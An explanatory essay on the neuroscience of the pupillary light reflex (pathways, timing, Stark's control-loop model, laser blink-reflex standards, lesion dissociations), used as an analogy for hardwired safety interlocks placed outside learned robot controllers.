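# The pupillary light reflex as a model for safety interlocks outside a learned controller

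## What is the pupillary light reflex, and why compare it with a safety interlock?

The pupillary light reflex is the automatic narrowing of both pupils when light enters either eye. The pupil is the opening in the iris, the coloured ring at the front of the eye, and its size controls how much light reaches the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. The reflex's nerve pathway is short. It runs through the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, and bypasses the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that interprets what the eyes see. Doctors routinely shine a light into one eye to check the retina, the optic nerve, the midbrain and the nerve that leads back to the iris, even in an unconscious patient.

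A robot whose behaviour comes from training can do the wrong thing quickly. Its designers may therefore want a simple, fixed mechanism that acts without waiting for the trained part, and that the trained part cannot block or gradually weaken. Industry has long used similar mechanisms, called safety interlocks. The pupillary light reflex looks like a biological example, though how good an example it is depends on its wiring.

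### From the retina to the iris

The retina's receptors for ordinary vision are rods, which work in dim light, and cones, which work in daylight and distinguish colours. In light, they release less of the chemical messenger glutamate. Bipolar cells pass this change on to the retinal ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. *Eyeing up the Future of the Pupillary Light Reflex in Neurodiagnostics* (Hall and Chilcott, 2018) describes a small minority of ganglion cells that are also receptors and matter greatly for the pupil. They contain their own pigment, melanopsin, which is most sensitive to blue light at about 482 nanometres. These melanopsin cells sense light directly and become more active in it.

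Early counts put melanopsin cells at about 2% of ganglion cells in mice and under 1% in humans. Cella and Mure (2026) point out in *Intrinsically photosensitive retinal ganglion cells* that both figures are probably too low, because the counts tended to miss cells that contain little melanopsin. The cells respond slowly to light on their own, but they also carry signals from rods and cones, which makes them faster and widens the range of brightness they can signal. Rods and cones start the pupil's constriction, and melanopsin keeps it going while the light lasts.

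Nearly all the light signals that drive the reflex seem to pass through these few melanopsin cells. Zele and Gamlin (2020), in *The Pupil*, report that Ostrin and colleagues injected the eyes of rhesus monkeys with a toxin that targets these cells. The higher the dose, the less the pupils narrowed in response to pulses of light, and at the highest dose a flickering light produced only brief, irregular constrictions. Rods and cones must therefore have little other access to the pupil.

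The fibres for the pupil leave the retina with the fibres for sight. Both run down the optic nerve to the optic chiasm, the junction behind the eyes where fibres from the nasal half of each retina cross to the other side of the brain, and on into the optic tract. They separate at the end of the tract. Most fibres end in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus that forwards signals to the visual cortex. According to Hutchins, in *The Pupillary Light Reflex*, about 10% continue to the midbrain, where they serve the pupil and other visual reflexes. The fibres for the pupil go to the olivary pretectal nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the pretectum.

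The pathways for the pupil reflex and for sight are not cleanly separated. *Intrinsically Photosensitive Retinal Ganglion Cells of the Human Retina* reports that in mice, melanopsin cells also send fibres to the lateral geniculate nucleus. Some of the cells that drive the pupil may therefore contribute to sight. The usual method, injecting a tracer into the tissue, can't settle this in living people.

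Such tracers, which nerve cells take up and carry along their fibres, did establish much of the next step in monkeys. In *Pupillary light reflex circuits in the macaque monkey*, May, Sun and colleagues (2019) injected them into the pretectum and looked for labelled fibre endings in the Edinger-Westphal nucleus, the midbrain cluster of motor neurons that controls the pupil and focuses the lens. In one animal they also labelled those motor neurons from the other end, through the ciliary ganglion, a relay station behind the eye. Electron microscopy showed that endings from the pretectum made direct contact with the motor neurons.

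*Pupillary light reflex circuits in the macaque monkey* suggests that the reflex needs only two synapses, or junctions between nerve cells, inside the brain. One connects melanopsin cells to the pretectum, and the other connects the pretectum to motor neurons. Only one animal received both tracers, and the pretectal injections spilled into neighbouring nuclei, but earlier work had found the same pattern in cats. Slower routes through other nuclei may also exist.

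The output path starts at the Edinger-Westphal nucleus, whose fibres leave the brain in the oculomotor nerve, which also serves most of the muscles that move the eye. The fibres end in the ciliary ganglion. From there, short nerves enter the eyeball and release acetylcholine onto the iris sphincter, a ring of muscle around the edge of the pupil that contracts and makes the pupil smaller. Atropine, the drug in some eye drops, blocks the sphincter's acetylcholine receptors, so the pupil widens even though every earlier stage of the circuit still works.

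### Why light in one eye narrows both pupils

The signal spreads to both sides of the brain at two points. At the chiasm, each eye's fibres divide between the left and right halves of the midbrain. Each pretectum then projects to both Edinger-Westphal nuclei, so each nucleus uses signals from both eyes to control the pupil on its own side.

*Binocular combination in the autonomic nervous system* (Segala, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 24 adults each. When one eye saw a flickering light and the other a steady light, both pupils followed the flicker equally. The brain combines the two eyes' signals below the cortex to control the pupils, separately from the process that combines them into a single visual scene.

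This arrangement lets a doctor tell a fault in the input from a fault in the output. *The diagnostic significance of pupillary reflex pathways* (Lisowski, Lisowska and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the optic nerve of one eye has failed, light in that eye narrows neither pupil, while light in the healthy eye narrows both. If the oculomotor nerve on one side has failed, the pupil on that side stays still whichever eye receives the light, and the other pupil reacts normally. In engineering terms, the reflex has redundancy in sensing but not in acting, because either eye can trigger both pupils but each sphincter depends on a single nerve.

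The pupil also responds to things other than light. Looking at a close object narrows both pupils through the same motor neurons. Attention, arousal and mental effort widen them, partly by inhibiting those neurons and partly through a second muscle, the iris dilator, which has a separate nerve supply through the spinal cord. May and colleagues found that the motor neurons for the pupil receive a larger share of inhibitory contacts than those for the lens. The fast route from the retina therefore ends on cells that other parts of the brain also influence, which is one reason Zele and Gamlin call the pupil's response "more than a simple light evoked reflex".

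### Learned controllers and interlocks

A learned controller is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from training. Its rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, which researchers often write as π: S → A, a function from states to actions. In *ReflexArc*, for example, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid robot with 29 joints. Fifty times a second, its policy takes in the joint positions, the robot's balance and the movement the robot is supposed to perform, and outputs a target position for each joint.

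The policy learned where to place the robot's feet through training, without anyone specifying it. During training, 4,096 simulated copies of the robot moved in parallel and scored higher the closer they stayed to recorded human motion. An algorithm adjusted the policy's numerical settings to raise that score. The finished rule is spread across those settings. Engineers can test what it does, but they cannot read it like a page of instructions, and further training can change any part of it.

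A safety interlock blocks or replaces an action when a specified dangerous condition holds, whatever the main controller commands. For example, opening the door of a microwave oven opens switches that cut power to the magnetron, the tube that generates the microwaves, so heating stops even if the timer is still running. This interlock depends only on whether the door is shut, not on the food or the chosen program.

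More elaborate interlocks check each proposed action. Princeton University describes such safety filters for cars. The driver steers and brakes freely until the car is about to cross a preset boundary, for instance by braking too late for a sharp corner, and then the system takes over. The main controller here is a person, but the idea of an interlock applies to any kind of controller, though one that can learn raises questions that an oven timer does not.

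The oven door switch has two states, whereas the pupil narrows by degrees, which reduces the light that triggered the reflex. In that respect the pupil is closer to a camera's automatic exposure. The reflex also works all day to keep the retina's illumination in a useful range, while a good interlock may go for years without acting. The comparison therefore has to rest on where the signals run and what can interfere with them, rather than on what the reflex does to light.

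### Four claims inside the comparison

People who compare a safety mechanism to a reflex usually mean several things at once. For the pupillary light reflex, the comparison consists of four claims, each with a counterpart that an engineer could check.

| Claim about the reflex | Counterpart for an interlock |
|---|---|
| It has its own pathway. | Signals run from sensor to actuator without passing through the learned controller. |
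| It is not learned. | Engineers specify the trigger and the response, and training changes neither. |
| The learned parts of the brain cannot override it. | While the trigger is present, nothing the learned controller puts out can prevent the response. |
| It can be switched on or off separately from sight. | Testers can disable or trigger the interlock while the controller runs unchanged, and the reverse. |

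A mechanism can satisfy some of these and fail others. For example, if programmers write a fixed speed limit into the same software module as a robot's policy, the limit is unlearned but has no pathway of its own, so a crash of that module removes both the limit and the policy.

The reflex's pathway is only partly separate from the pathway for sight. The two share the eye, the optic nerve and the optic tract, and the reflex shares its motor neurons with the response to near objects. Only the stretch in between belongs to the reflex alone. Cutting an optic nerve therefore abolishes both sight in that eye and the response of both pupils to light falling on it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both the main system and the mechanism meant to protect against it. A robot has the same weakness if its interlock and its policy depend on the same camera.

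A mechanism called a reflex can still be learned. In *AEGIS*, Chen (2026) presents what he calls a backup reflex for robot arms. A small neural network reads the internal activity of the policy in charge, predicts whether the task will fail, and if so hands control to a larger policy. In simulation, this rescued 10.1% of the attempts that the weaker policy lost on its own, about twice as many as the same amount of help at badly chosen moments. The device is useful, but it is not much like a reflex, because its trigger is learned, its response is another trained policy, and its only input is the internal activity of the controller it monitors.

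The claim about override depends on the difference between modulating, overriding and retraining a reflex. Modulating it changes the size of the response, overriding it prevents the response even when the trigger is present, and retraining it makes a lasting change to what triggers it. Arousal plainly modulates the pupil's response, but that alone is not an override. Similarly, a microwave door that cut the power a few milliseconds late on some days would still be an interlock. A controller that could hold the response at zero would be able to override the reflex.

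Neuroscientists call it a dissociation when one function is lost and another is spared. If an injury does this, the two functions cannot depend wholly on the same parts. Dissociations are therefore a useful test of whether a pathway is separate, because diagrams of both brains and machines leave out connections. Lisowski and colleagues note that the light reflex can survive in people who have lost all sight through damage higher up the visual pathway.

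### How far others have taken the comparison

No published work appears to use the pupil as the basis for an argument about AI safety mechanisms, but reflexes in general are a familiar model in robotics. Wang and colleagues' review of the field lists robots that react to looming (the rapid growth of an approaching object's image), withdraw from touch or protect themselves in a fall, but none modeled on the pupil. Their own humanoid pulls away from unexpected contact through a path that reaches the motors within 10 milliseconds, before the walking policy's next update.

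Pain reflexes are a more common model than the pupillary light reflex. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) asked people to judge three ways for a robot arm with pressure-sensitive skin to recoil from touch. One copied how the human withdrawal reflex varies with the place touched, but it did not come first on any measure. A cruder version, which always retreated the same way towards the robot's base, scored best for feeling safe and for seeming human. These ratings are impressions and do not show which recoil prevents more damage, but they suggest that copying biology closely does not guarantee a better mechanism.

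From 1957 onwards, Lawrence Stark and colleagues analysed the pupillary light reflex as a control system, describing mathematically how the size of the pupil follows changes in light. Stark (1993) reviews that work in *The Pupil as a Paradigm Example of a Neurological Control System*. They used engineering tools to understand a biological feedback loop and did not consider how to guard against a faulty controller.

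Some work applying neuroscience to AI safety comes close to comparing the reflex with an interlock. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites reviews of pupillometry, the measurement of pupil size, which treat the pupil as a readout of attention. The closest theory is that of the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, which Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarises. Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns from experience and a smaller, mostly hardwired part that sets the goals and reward signals for that learning. The hardwired part is essentially the hypothalamus and the brainstem, so it includes the pupil's midbrain circuit. However, the insight Asterisk draws for AI is about how the hardwired part teaches the learning part. Teaching affects behaviour only through what the learner learns, which can be the wrong lesson. An interlock acts on the output directly, so it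 can stop a dangerous action even when the training has gone wrong.

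## How fast is the reflex, and how much does it protect the eye?

When a bright light comes on, the pupil does not move for about a fifth of a second. It then narrows quickly and reaches its smallest size about 1.5 seconds after the light appeared, according to *Pupillometry* (Mathôt, 2018). The pupil stops narrowing sooner after a brief flash. In *Pupil light reflex in young elite athletes*, the pupils began to narrow 0.253 seconds after the flash on average and kept narrowing for another 0.586 seconds.

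The reflex's latency, the delay before the pupil starts to move, depends on how bright the light is. *Pupillary Reactions to Light*, an older review, gives a latency of more than 500 milliseconds for flashes that a dark-adapted eye can barely see. For flashes at least a hundred million times brighter, it falls to about 240 milliseconds. Latency also increases by roughly one millisecond per year of age, according to *Understanding the effects of mild traumatic brain injury on the pupillary light reflex*.

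The pupil widens much more slowly than it narrows. *A haploscope based binocular pupillometer system to quantify the dynamics* reports time constants of 250 milliseconds for narrowing and 1,260 milliseconds for widening. A time constant is the time a response takes to complete about 63% of its change. After a strong blue light, the pupil can stay slightly narrowed for many minutes.

The reflex is slow by engineering standards. The Unitree G1 humanoid's contact reflex reaches its motors within 10 milliseconds, while the pupil takes at least twenty times as long to start moving. The pupil is also slow compared with the eye's own movements. People shift their gaze about three times a second, so if the pupil adjusted only after each shift, it would often respond after the eye had moved on. Mathôt and colleagues found that the pupil partly compensates by starting to adjust weakly to the brightness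 of the next target while the eyes are still moving towards it. This early adjustment comes from attention to the target, so it can't happen when a light is unexpected.

### How much light the pupil keeps out

The human pupil's diameter ranges from about 8 millimetres in the dark to about 2 in bright light. The light it admits depends on its area, which grows with the square of the diameter, so full narrowing cuts the light by a factor of (8/2)² = 16.

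Most responses are smaller than that. *B-mode ultrasound assessment of pupillary function* reports measurements of 100 adults through closed eyelids. Their left pupils averaged 4.7 millimetres across at rest and 2.8 millimetres in response to a light, so their area shrank by a factor of about 2.8. The closed lids dimmed the light, so open eyes might have responded more strongly.

Even a factor of 16 is small compared with the range of light in which people can see. The flashes in *Pupillary Reactions to Light* spanned about nine powers of ten in brightness, and a factor of 16 is only 1.2 powers of ten. The rest of the visual system must therefore handle a factor of about 60 million. Most of that adaptation happens in the retina, which switches between rods and cones and adjusts how strongly its cells respond.

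The latency limits protection further. Even if a pupil narrowed instantly from 8 millimetres to 2 after a latency of 0.25 seconds, it would still admit about 30% of the light that a fully open pupil admits during the first second of a steady bright light. Five-sixths of that would enter before the pupil moved. Real pupils admit more, because they take most of a second to narrow. The reflex gives no protection against a flash shorter than the latency.

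The reflex also has a maximum speed and strength. In *Pupillary Reactions to Light*, increasing the flash intensity beyond about nine powers of ten above the visual threshold kept the pupil small for longer, but did not make it narrow sooner, faster or further. A very sleepy person's pupil is already small and hardly reacts to light.

### Protection, adaptation or sharper sight?

The pupillary light reflex, which people often assume exists to protect the retina, can give it some protection in prolonged light. Melanopsin cells keep the pupil small for as long as the light lasts, and a sixteenfold cut in an all-day dose of light is considerable. The reflex is too slow and too weak to protect the eye from sudden dangers.

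On a second account, the reflex is part of how the eye adapts to brightness. The pupil keeps the light on the retina within a narrower range and acts within about a second. But it contributes so little of the total adjustment that adaptation alone does not obviously explain why the eye needs a movable iris.

Mathôt emphasises a third function, image quality. A small pupil gives a sharper image and keeps objects in focus over a wider range of distances, while a large one makes faint things easier to detect. The eye can give up some light for sharpness only when light is plentiful. This account also explains why the pupil narrows when someone looks at a close object, which the other two don't, since the light may not have changed.

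The three accounts are compatible, and Mathôt thinks pupil responses probably serve many functions, some of which nobody fully understands. But the reflex's speed and range make it a poor safety cut-out for the eye, so it is hard to see emergency protection as its main function.

### Stark's feedback loop

When the pupil narrows, it reduces the light that made it narrow, which engineers call negative feedback. Negative feedback usually steadies a system, but it can make the system oscillate if it acts too strongly and too late. In the 1950s Lawrence Stark set out to measure how close the pupil comes to oscillating.

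He first had to separate the pupil's response from its effect on the light. He focused a beam so narrowly that it passed through the centre of the pupil however far the iris moved. The pupil still reacted to the beam, but its reaction no longer changed how much light reached the retina, so the feedback loop was open. Stark then made the light brighten and dim smoothly at different frequencies, and compared the size and timing of the pupil's swings with those of the light. A short formula fitted the results:

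G(s) = 0.16 e^(−0.18s) / (1 + 0.1s)³

G is the loop's transfer function, which describes how one trip around the loop alters a change in light, and s stands for frequency. The 0.16 is the gain for slow changes, so if the light rises by 10%, the pupil's area shrinks by 1.6%. The exponential term is a pure delay of 0.18 seconds. The denominator represents three slow stages in a row, each with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, which Stark attributes to the nerves and muscles of the iris. *The Human Pupil Servomechanism* (1964) uses the same formula in a simulation on a desktop analogue computer. Stark's 1993 chapter rounds the delay to 0.2 seconds.

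The reflex regulates light only weakly, because its gain is just 0.16. With the loop closed, a small, lasting change in light is divided by 1.16 (one plus the gain), so a 10% rise in brightness reaches the retina as a rise of about 8.6%. If that proportion held across nine powers of ten in brightness, the pupil's area would change about seventeenfold, close to the sixteenfold range of real pupils. Some of the agreement must be luck, because Stark's formula describes only small changes around a steady level.

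Delay matters because of what happens when the light ripples. Each rise in light makes the pupil narrow, but if the narrowing comes half a cycle late, it arrives when the light is already dipping and deepens the dip. The ripple keeps itself going if it also returns from each trip around the loop at least as large as it started. To find out when this would happen, one first looks for the frequency at which the total lag is half a cycle, or π radians:

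0.18ω + 3 arctan(0.1ω) = π

Here ω is the frequency in radians per second. The solution is about 7.13, which is 1.13 cycles per second. The pure delay accounts for about 74 of the 180 degrees of lag, and the three slow stages account for the rest. The gain at that frequency is

0.16 / (1 + 0.713²)^1.5 ≈ 0.086

A ripple at 1.13 cycles per second therefore comes back at less than a tenth of its original size and soon dies out. The gain would have to rise by a factor of 1/0.086, or nearly twelve, to keep it going. Using Stark's rounded delay of 0.2 seconds changes these figures only slightly, to 1.08 cycles per second and a factor of eleven.

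Stark and his colleagues tested this prediction by raising the gain in living eyes. They focused the light on the border between the iris and the pupil, where a tiny movement of the iris blocks or admits a large part of the beam. The pupil began to oscillate by itself, at the frequency they had calculated from the open-loop measurements. They then used drugs to slow the pupil's response, measured it again and calculated a lower frequency. When they raised the gain in the drugged eye, the pupil oscillated at that frequency. The second result is more convincing because the formula correctly predicted the effect of a change in the system.

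Normal pupils also fluctuate in steady light, but Stark attributes this to noise. The fluctuations are almost identical in both eyes, so they cannot come mainly from the muscles of each iris. He also warns that the formula leaves out slow adaptation in the retina and the many ways the response is not proportional to the light, such as the difference in speed between narrowing and widening.

### Delay and gain in an automatic safety loop

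The table repeats this calculation, using Stark's formula, with one part of the pupil's circuit changed in each row.

| Loop | Rise in gain that starts an oscillation | Frequency of the oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| As Stark measured it | 11.6-fold | 1.1 Hz |
| Delay doubled to 0.36 seconds | 8.6-fold | 0.8 Hz |
| No delay, same slow stages | 50-fold | 2.8 Hz |
| Same delay, no slow stages | 6.3-fold | 2.8 Hz |

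With a longer delay, the loop starts to oscillate at a lower gain. The last row describes an iris that moves instantly once the signal arrives. Surprisingly, it would oscillate at a lower gain than the real iris, whose slow muscles damp fast ripples. Fitting a faster motor to a safety loop without shortening the delay in its sensor or software can therefore make the loop less stable.

An interlock that switches fully on or off at a threshold effectively has a very high gain there. If its action also removes its trigger, it can switch back and forth. A thermal cut-out does this when it stops an overheating motor, lets it cool slightly, restarts it and stops it again. Engineers prevent this by setting the restart temperature below the shut-off temperature or by requiring someone to reset the device by hand. The microwave door switch avoids this problem because cutting the power does not close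 the door.

### When laser standards relied on a reflex

Laser safety is a real test of relying on the eye to protect itself. International standards classify lasers by how dangerous they are. Class 2 covers visible lasers of up to 1 milliwatt, such as many pointers and laser spirit levels, and its limits assume that an accidental exposure lasts no more than 0.25 seconds. According to *Gefährdungen durch Laserpointer* (2005), a recommendation by Germany's radiation protection commission (Strahlenschutzkommission), the standard view was that the pupil reflex, blinking and turning away would together end the exposure in that time.

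The pupil could contribute almost nothing to this. After 0.25 seconds it has barely begun to constrict, and it never closes completely. A thin beam through its centre would also pass through a 2-millimetre opening unblocked, as the beam did in Stark's experiment. The assumption therefore depended on blinking and on movements of the eyes and head.

Blinking is a separate reflex that uses its own muscle, the orbicularis oculi, to close the eyelids. It blocks nearly all the light, whereas the pupil only reduces it. The two reflexes may still share a sensor. Hackley and Johnson (2023), in *The Photic Blink Reflex as an Index of Photophobia*, review evidence that blinks in response to bright light also reflect melanopsin activity in the retina.

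The 0.25-second figure had a weak basis. BAuA's *Damit nichts ins Auge geht* (2010), a brochure from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, traces it to experiments that Gerathewohl and Strughold published in 1953. They used flashes as glaring as an atomic bomb's. People who were not looking straight at the light took an average of 350 milliseconds to blink, and about 19% did not react. Those who looked directly at it averaged about 180 milliseconds in one experiment and 255 in another. The standards later adopted 250 milliseconds for lasers without further tests.

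Hans-Dieter Reidenbach, a researcher in Cologne, ran those tests for BAuA decades later. In the first project, volunteers rested their heads on a support while a Class 2 beam shone into one eye. Only 17% of the 1,193 volunteers blinked. Age, sex and glasses made no clear difference, but green light caused more blinks than red.

In the second project, people could move their heads. Some faced a laser line that swept across them, and others were exposed to the beam while concentrating on a task, such as lining up a target through two pinholes. Again, 17% of the 2,022 people tested blinked or closed their eyes, and only 6% of 829 people protected themselves in another way. Reidenbach's earlier summary, *Results from two research projects concerning aversion responses* (2005), gives similar figures. Of 2,250 volunteers, 18.36% blinked, and of 796, 4.65% moved their head or eyes. The share who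 blinked ranged from 13.8% to 36.1%, depending on the light source and the set-up.

In Reidenbach's studies, roughly one person in five had the protection, but the Strahlenschutzkommission mistakenly reported that one in five lacked it.

In a 1999 test, 80% to 90% of volunteers blinked at a camera flash. A flash probably triggers more blinks than a laser because it lights up a large area of the retina, while the eye focuses a laser beam to a tiny spot that stimulates few cells. Reidenbach's volunteers blinked more often when he enlarged the spot, although even a cluster of 80 light-emitting diodes made only 29% of them react. But light endangers the retina when its power is concentrated on a small area, so the blink reflex responds least to the kind of light that is most likely to burn. An interlock has the same flaw if its sensor measures something only loosely related to the hazard.

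Instructions helped more than reflexes did. Of the people told beforehand to close their eyes and turn away, 34% closed their eyes and 18% reacted in another way, compared with 14% and 2% of those given no instructions. About 80% of the instructed group had protected themselves within one second according to BAuA's German text, or two seconds according to the English version quoted in *Keeping an eye on safety*.

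### Why Class 2 lasers were still fairly safe

*Study questions Class 2 safety* (2002) reported Reidenbach's conclusion that Class 2 lasers no longer counted as safe. Schulmeister and Jean disagreed in *The risk of retinal injury from Class 2 and visible Class 3R lasers* (2010). They accepted that most people don't blink, but argued that Class 2 lasers are safe because their power cannot exceed 1 milliwatt, and that the blink reflex had only been a convenient explanation for users.

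The power needed to injure the retina falls only slowly as an exposure gets longer. For a narrow visible beam lasting t seconds, up to ten seconds, the permitted power in watts is 0.0007 × t^(−0.25). This gives about 1 milliwatt for 0.25 seconds and 0.47 milliwatts for 5 seconds, so making the exposure twenty times as long only about halves the limit. Someone who stares into a Class 2 beam for 5 seconds exceeds the limit by a factor of about two, but the limit includes a wide margin. In experiments on rhesus monkeys, the power that caused visible injury in half of the exposures lasting about 0.25 seconds was roughly ten times the limit. Schulmeister and Jean calculated that 1 milliwatt of green light for 5 seconds was a third of the injury threshold, even under a pessimistic assumption about how tightly the eye focuses the beam.

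The calculation also doesn't count any protection from the pupil constricting. It averages the light over a 7-millimetre opening, about the width of a fully open pupil. The standard's written explanation relied on reflexes, but its numbers included a margin in case they failed.

That margin has limits, because long staring at blue or green beams can cause chemical damage, and sedated patients may not look away. Dazzle is also dangerous, because a driver or pilot who briefly cannot see may crash even if the eye is uninjured. Reidenbach told ZWP online, a German dental news outlet, that 0.1 seconds of laser light can impair vision, whereas the pupil needs at least a second to constrict fully.

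After the studies, the rules changed. From 2007, the official guidance on Germany's laser accident regulations told users not to rely on the blink reflex and to close their eyes or turn away deliberately. The 2008 edition of the European standard added similar instructions. But some guidance, such as the University of Essex's *Lasers and laser pointers safety*, still attributes protection from Class 2 lasers to the blink reflex.

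For stronger lasers, safety rules put the main protection in the equipment. The University of Exeter requires remote interlocks, key switches and beam shutters for Classes 3B and 4, along with protective eyewear where appropriate. BAuA ranks technical measures above training and eyewear because they can prevent a hazard from arising, for bystanders as well as users.

### Limiting inputs and limiting actions

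A beam shutter limits the light a laser can send into its surroundings, whereas the pupil limits the light that enters the eye from the surroundings. The pupil does not restrict the person's actions, so a driver whose pupils work perfectly can still steer into a wall.

The pupil's closest counterpart in a robot would be a device that limits the light reaching its camera, or a filter that removes sensor readings outside a set range. Such a device can protect the sensor, and it may prevent errors that unfamiliar inputs would cause in the learned controller. But a controller can choose a dangerous action even when its inputs are good, so most interlocks act between the controller and the motor, heater or beam.

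Limiting actions is usually harder than limiting inputs. The pupil limits the same light it responds to, so it needs no information about how that light will change. A safety filter for a robot has to predict where a proposed movement would lead, which depends on the robot's speed, its load and any obstacles in its way.

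## Is the reflex separate from seeing?

The nerve fibres for the pupil separate from those for sight at the end of the optic tract, but that alone does not prove that the two functions work independently. Researchers test this by checking what still works after an injury, a deleted gene or a drug has disabled one part of the system.

### Single and double dissociation

Suppose a car's starter motor fails while its radio still plays. This single dissociation does not show that the two devices have separate power supplies, because starting an engine takes far more current than playing music, and a weak battery would have the same effect. Now suppose that in another car the radio is dead but the engine starts. A weak battery cannot explain both cases. Together they form a double dissociation, which is good evidence that each device depends on something the other does not need. The devices may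 still share parts, such as the battery, and a flat battery would stop both from working.

A double dissociation between seeing and the pupillary light reflex requires some people who cannot see but whose pupils react to light, and others who see well but whose pupils do not. Neurologists know both kinds of patient, though neither kind is as clear-cut as it sounds.

### Damage to the visual cortex

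In the 1880s, the neurologist Carl Wernicke publicised the idea that the reflex was a simple loop through the brainstem, and from then on doctors treated it almost as a law of nature, according to *The pupillary light reflex pathway* (Wilhelm and Kardon, 1997). If they were right, damage to the visual cortex should blind part of the visual field but leave the pupil's response to light there unchanged.

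Kelbsch, Stingl and colleagues (2021), in *How lesions at different locations along the visual pathway influence pupillary reactions*, tested 28 patients, 12 of whom had damage behind the optic chiasm. They lit a small coloured spot for one second at each of 25 places in the visual field and filmed the pupil. A red spot narrowed the pupil by 10.6% on average where patients could see, but by only 6.8% in the blind areas of those 12. With a dimmer red spot, the figures were 7.7% and 4.1%, so between half and two-thirds of the response survived. Some of the 12 had damage in the optic tract, before the pupil's fibres branch off, so part of the loss may not be due to cortical damage. But *Gaze-Contingent Flicker Pupil Perimetry*, by other researchers, also reports weaker pupil responses in the damaged fields of patients with cerebral visual impairments.

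In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025) showed images for three seconds at a time to eight people who were blind in part of the visual field after a stroke or head injury. Four were often vaguely aware of images in the blind part, and their pupils reacted weakly. The other four rarely noticed anything. As a group, their pupils showed no response to a bright white image, although the researchers had expected them to narrow anyway.

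The brightness of the light explains this better than a dependence on awareness does. Kronemer and colleagues point to an earlier study in which some people with cerebral blindness responded only after time in the dark, and only to very bright light such as direct sunlight. Kelbsch and colleagues cite similar work, in which large, bright stimuli narrowed the pupil about equally from the blind and the seeing side, while small, faint ones did not. The midbrain route therefore seems enough for strong light, but the response to weak light also needs the cortex.

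Time since the injury complicates the comparison. When the visual cortex dies, the retinal ganglion cells that used to supply it can slowly waste away. Kelbsch and colleagues had retinal scans for six of their patients. In one, about two weeks after the injury, the ganglion cell layer was about equally thick on the blind and seeing sides, and the pupil narrowed by 12% and 13% respectively. In another, 14 years after the injury, the layer in the right eye was 15 micrometres thick on the blind side and 58 on the seeing side, and the pupil narrowed by 1% and 6% respectively. A weak reflex long after a stroke may therefore be due to retinal damage rather than the missing cortex.

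Strokes elsewhere in the cortex have smaller effects. Peinkhofer, Martens and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of Strategic Cortical Infarctions on Pupillary Function*, measured the pupils of 50 patients a day after doctors had removed a clot from an artery in the brain. Half had damage in the insula or the frontal eye field, two areas that may influence the pupil. Another 25 patients, who had had heart attacks, served as controls. All 75 people had a normal reflex, which began after about 0.24 seconds in every group. The groups differed only subtly, in how the pupils widened again. The study excluded strokes at the back of the brain, so it did not test the visual cortex. *Cortical modulation of pupillary function* describes an older study of 363 stroke patients, in which 5% had pupils that responded unequally.

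People with healthy brains provide another test, because everyone has a natural blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The brain fills the gap with whatever surrounds it. Miyamoto and Murakami (2015), in *Pupillary light reflex to light inside the natural blind spot*, placed a red ring around the blind spot, so that people saw a complete red disc. The filled-in part of the disc did not trigger the reflex. A white disc covering the blind spot narrowed the pupil more than a white ring around it, although the two should look the same. Melanopsin cells probably detected the extra light.

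Perceived brightness can still affect pupil size, though less than physical light does. In Kronemer and colleagues' experiment, an image with an illusory glow narrowed the pupils of people with normal sight more than an equally bright image without one.

### Blindness that starts in the retina

Some people are blind because their rods and cones have died, though their ganglion cells and visual cortex remain. *Short-Wavelength Light Sensitivity of Circadian, Pupillary, and Visual Awareness in Humans* (Zaidi, Hull and colleagues, 2007) describes an 87-year-old woman with no detectable rod or cone function. Her pupils did not react to a penlight, the standard clinical test, but they narrowed when she was shown bright light for ten seconds. They were most sensitive at about 480 nanometres, which matches melanopsin.

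The researchers then asked her which of two time intervals contained a light. She hesitated because she believed she could not see any light. At 481 nanometres she chose correctly far more often than chance would allow, and she called what she noticed "brightness". She failed at seven other wavelengths, including 460 and 500 nanometres, which is odd because melanopsin absorbs light at those two wavelengths fairly well. The result also comes from one person and needs repeating. If it holds, the cells that drive the reflex also gave her a little sight. Her case separates the reflex from detailed vision, but not from all awareness of light. Melanopsin also contributes to ordinary vision, including sensitivity to contrast, as Contreras, Nobleman and colleagues note in *Melanopsin phototransduction*.

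### People who see but whose pupils barely react

The opposite pattern occurs in Parinaud's syndrome, which can result when a pineal tumour damages the back of the midbrain. The pupils hardly react to light but still narrow when the patient looks at something close. *Understanding Parinaud's Syndrome* explains that the fibres for the light reflex run near the back of the midbrain, while those for near focus run further forward. Lisowski and colleagues point out that damage further forward can abolish the near response as well.

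The surviving near response shows that the oculomotor nerve and the iris sphincter still work, and normal sight shows that the retina and optic nerve do too. The fault must therefore lie between the optic nerve and the oculomotor nerve, in or near the pretectum.

In *Pupil response components*, Binda, Straßer and colleagues (2017) examined four patients with the syndrome, aged 26 to 60, who had last been treated for a tumour or cyst 10 to 26 years earlier. Their visual fields were unremarkable and their near responses intact, but their light reflexes were strongly impaired. Together with people who are blind from cortical damage but keep the reflex, these patients show a double dissociation between sight and the light reflex.

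The experiment tested whether attention affects the pupil through the pretectum. The patients and nine controls kept their eyes on a central point while two discs appeared on either side for nine seconds, one brighter than the grey background and one darker. They attended to one disc without looking at it and reported whether a small dot on it changed colour. The controls' pupils narrowed briefly when the discs appeared, but the patients' did not, as expected with a damaged light reflex. Even so, pupils in both groups were smaller when people attended to the bright disc. The effect was statistically reliable in the patients, although three of the four spotted only 66% to 75% of the colour changes, while the controls spotted more than 90%.

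If the damage left no working cells in the pretectum, information about brightness can therefore reach the pupil's motor neurons without passing through it. Binda and colleagues suggest that a bypass could also explain the small, slow reaction to light that remains in Parinaud's syndrome. The bypass might run from the visual cortex to the Edinger-Westphal nucleus, or light might reduce the normal inhibition of that nucleus. Nobody has traced either route in detail.

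Neurologists have revised the idea that the reflex is purely subcortical. Most of the response to strong light goes through the pretectum, but cortical damage weakens the response to faint light, and pretectal damage leaves a small response behind.

### Mice without rods, cones or melanopsin

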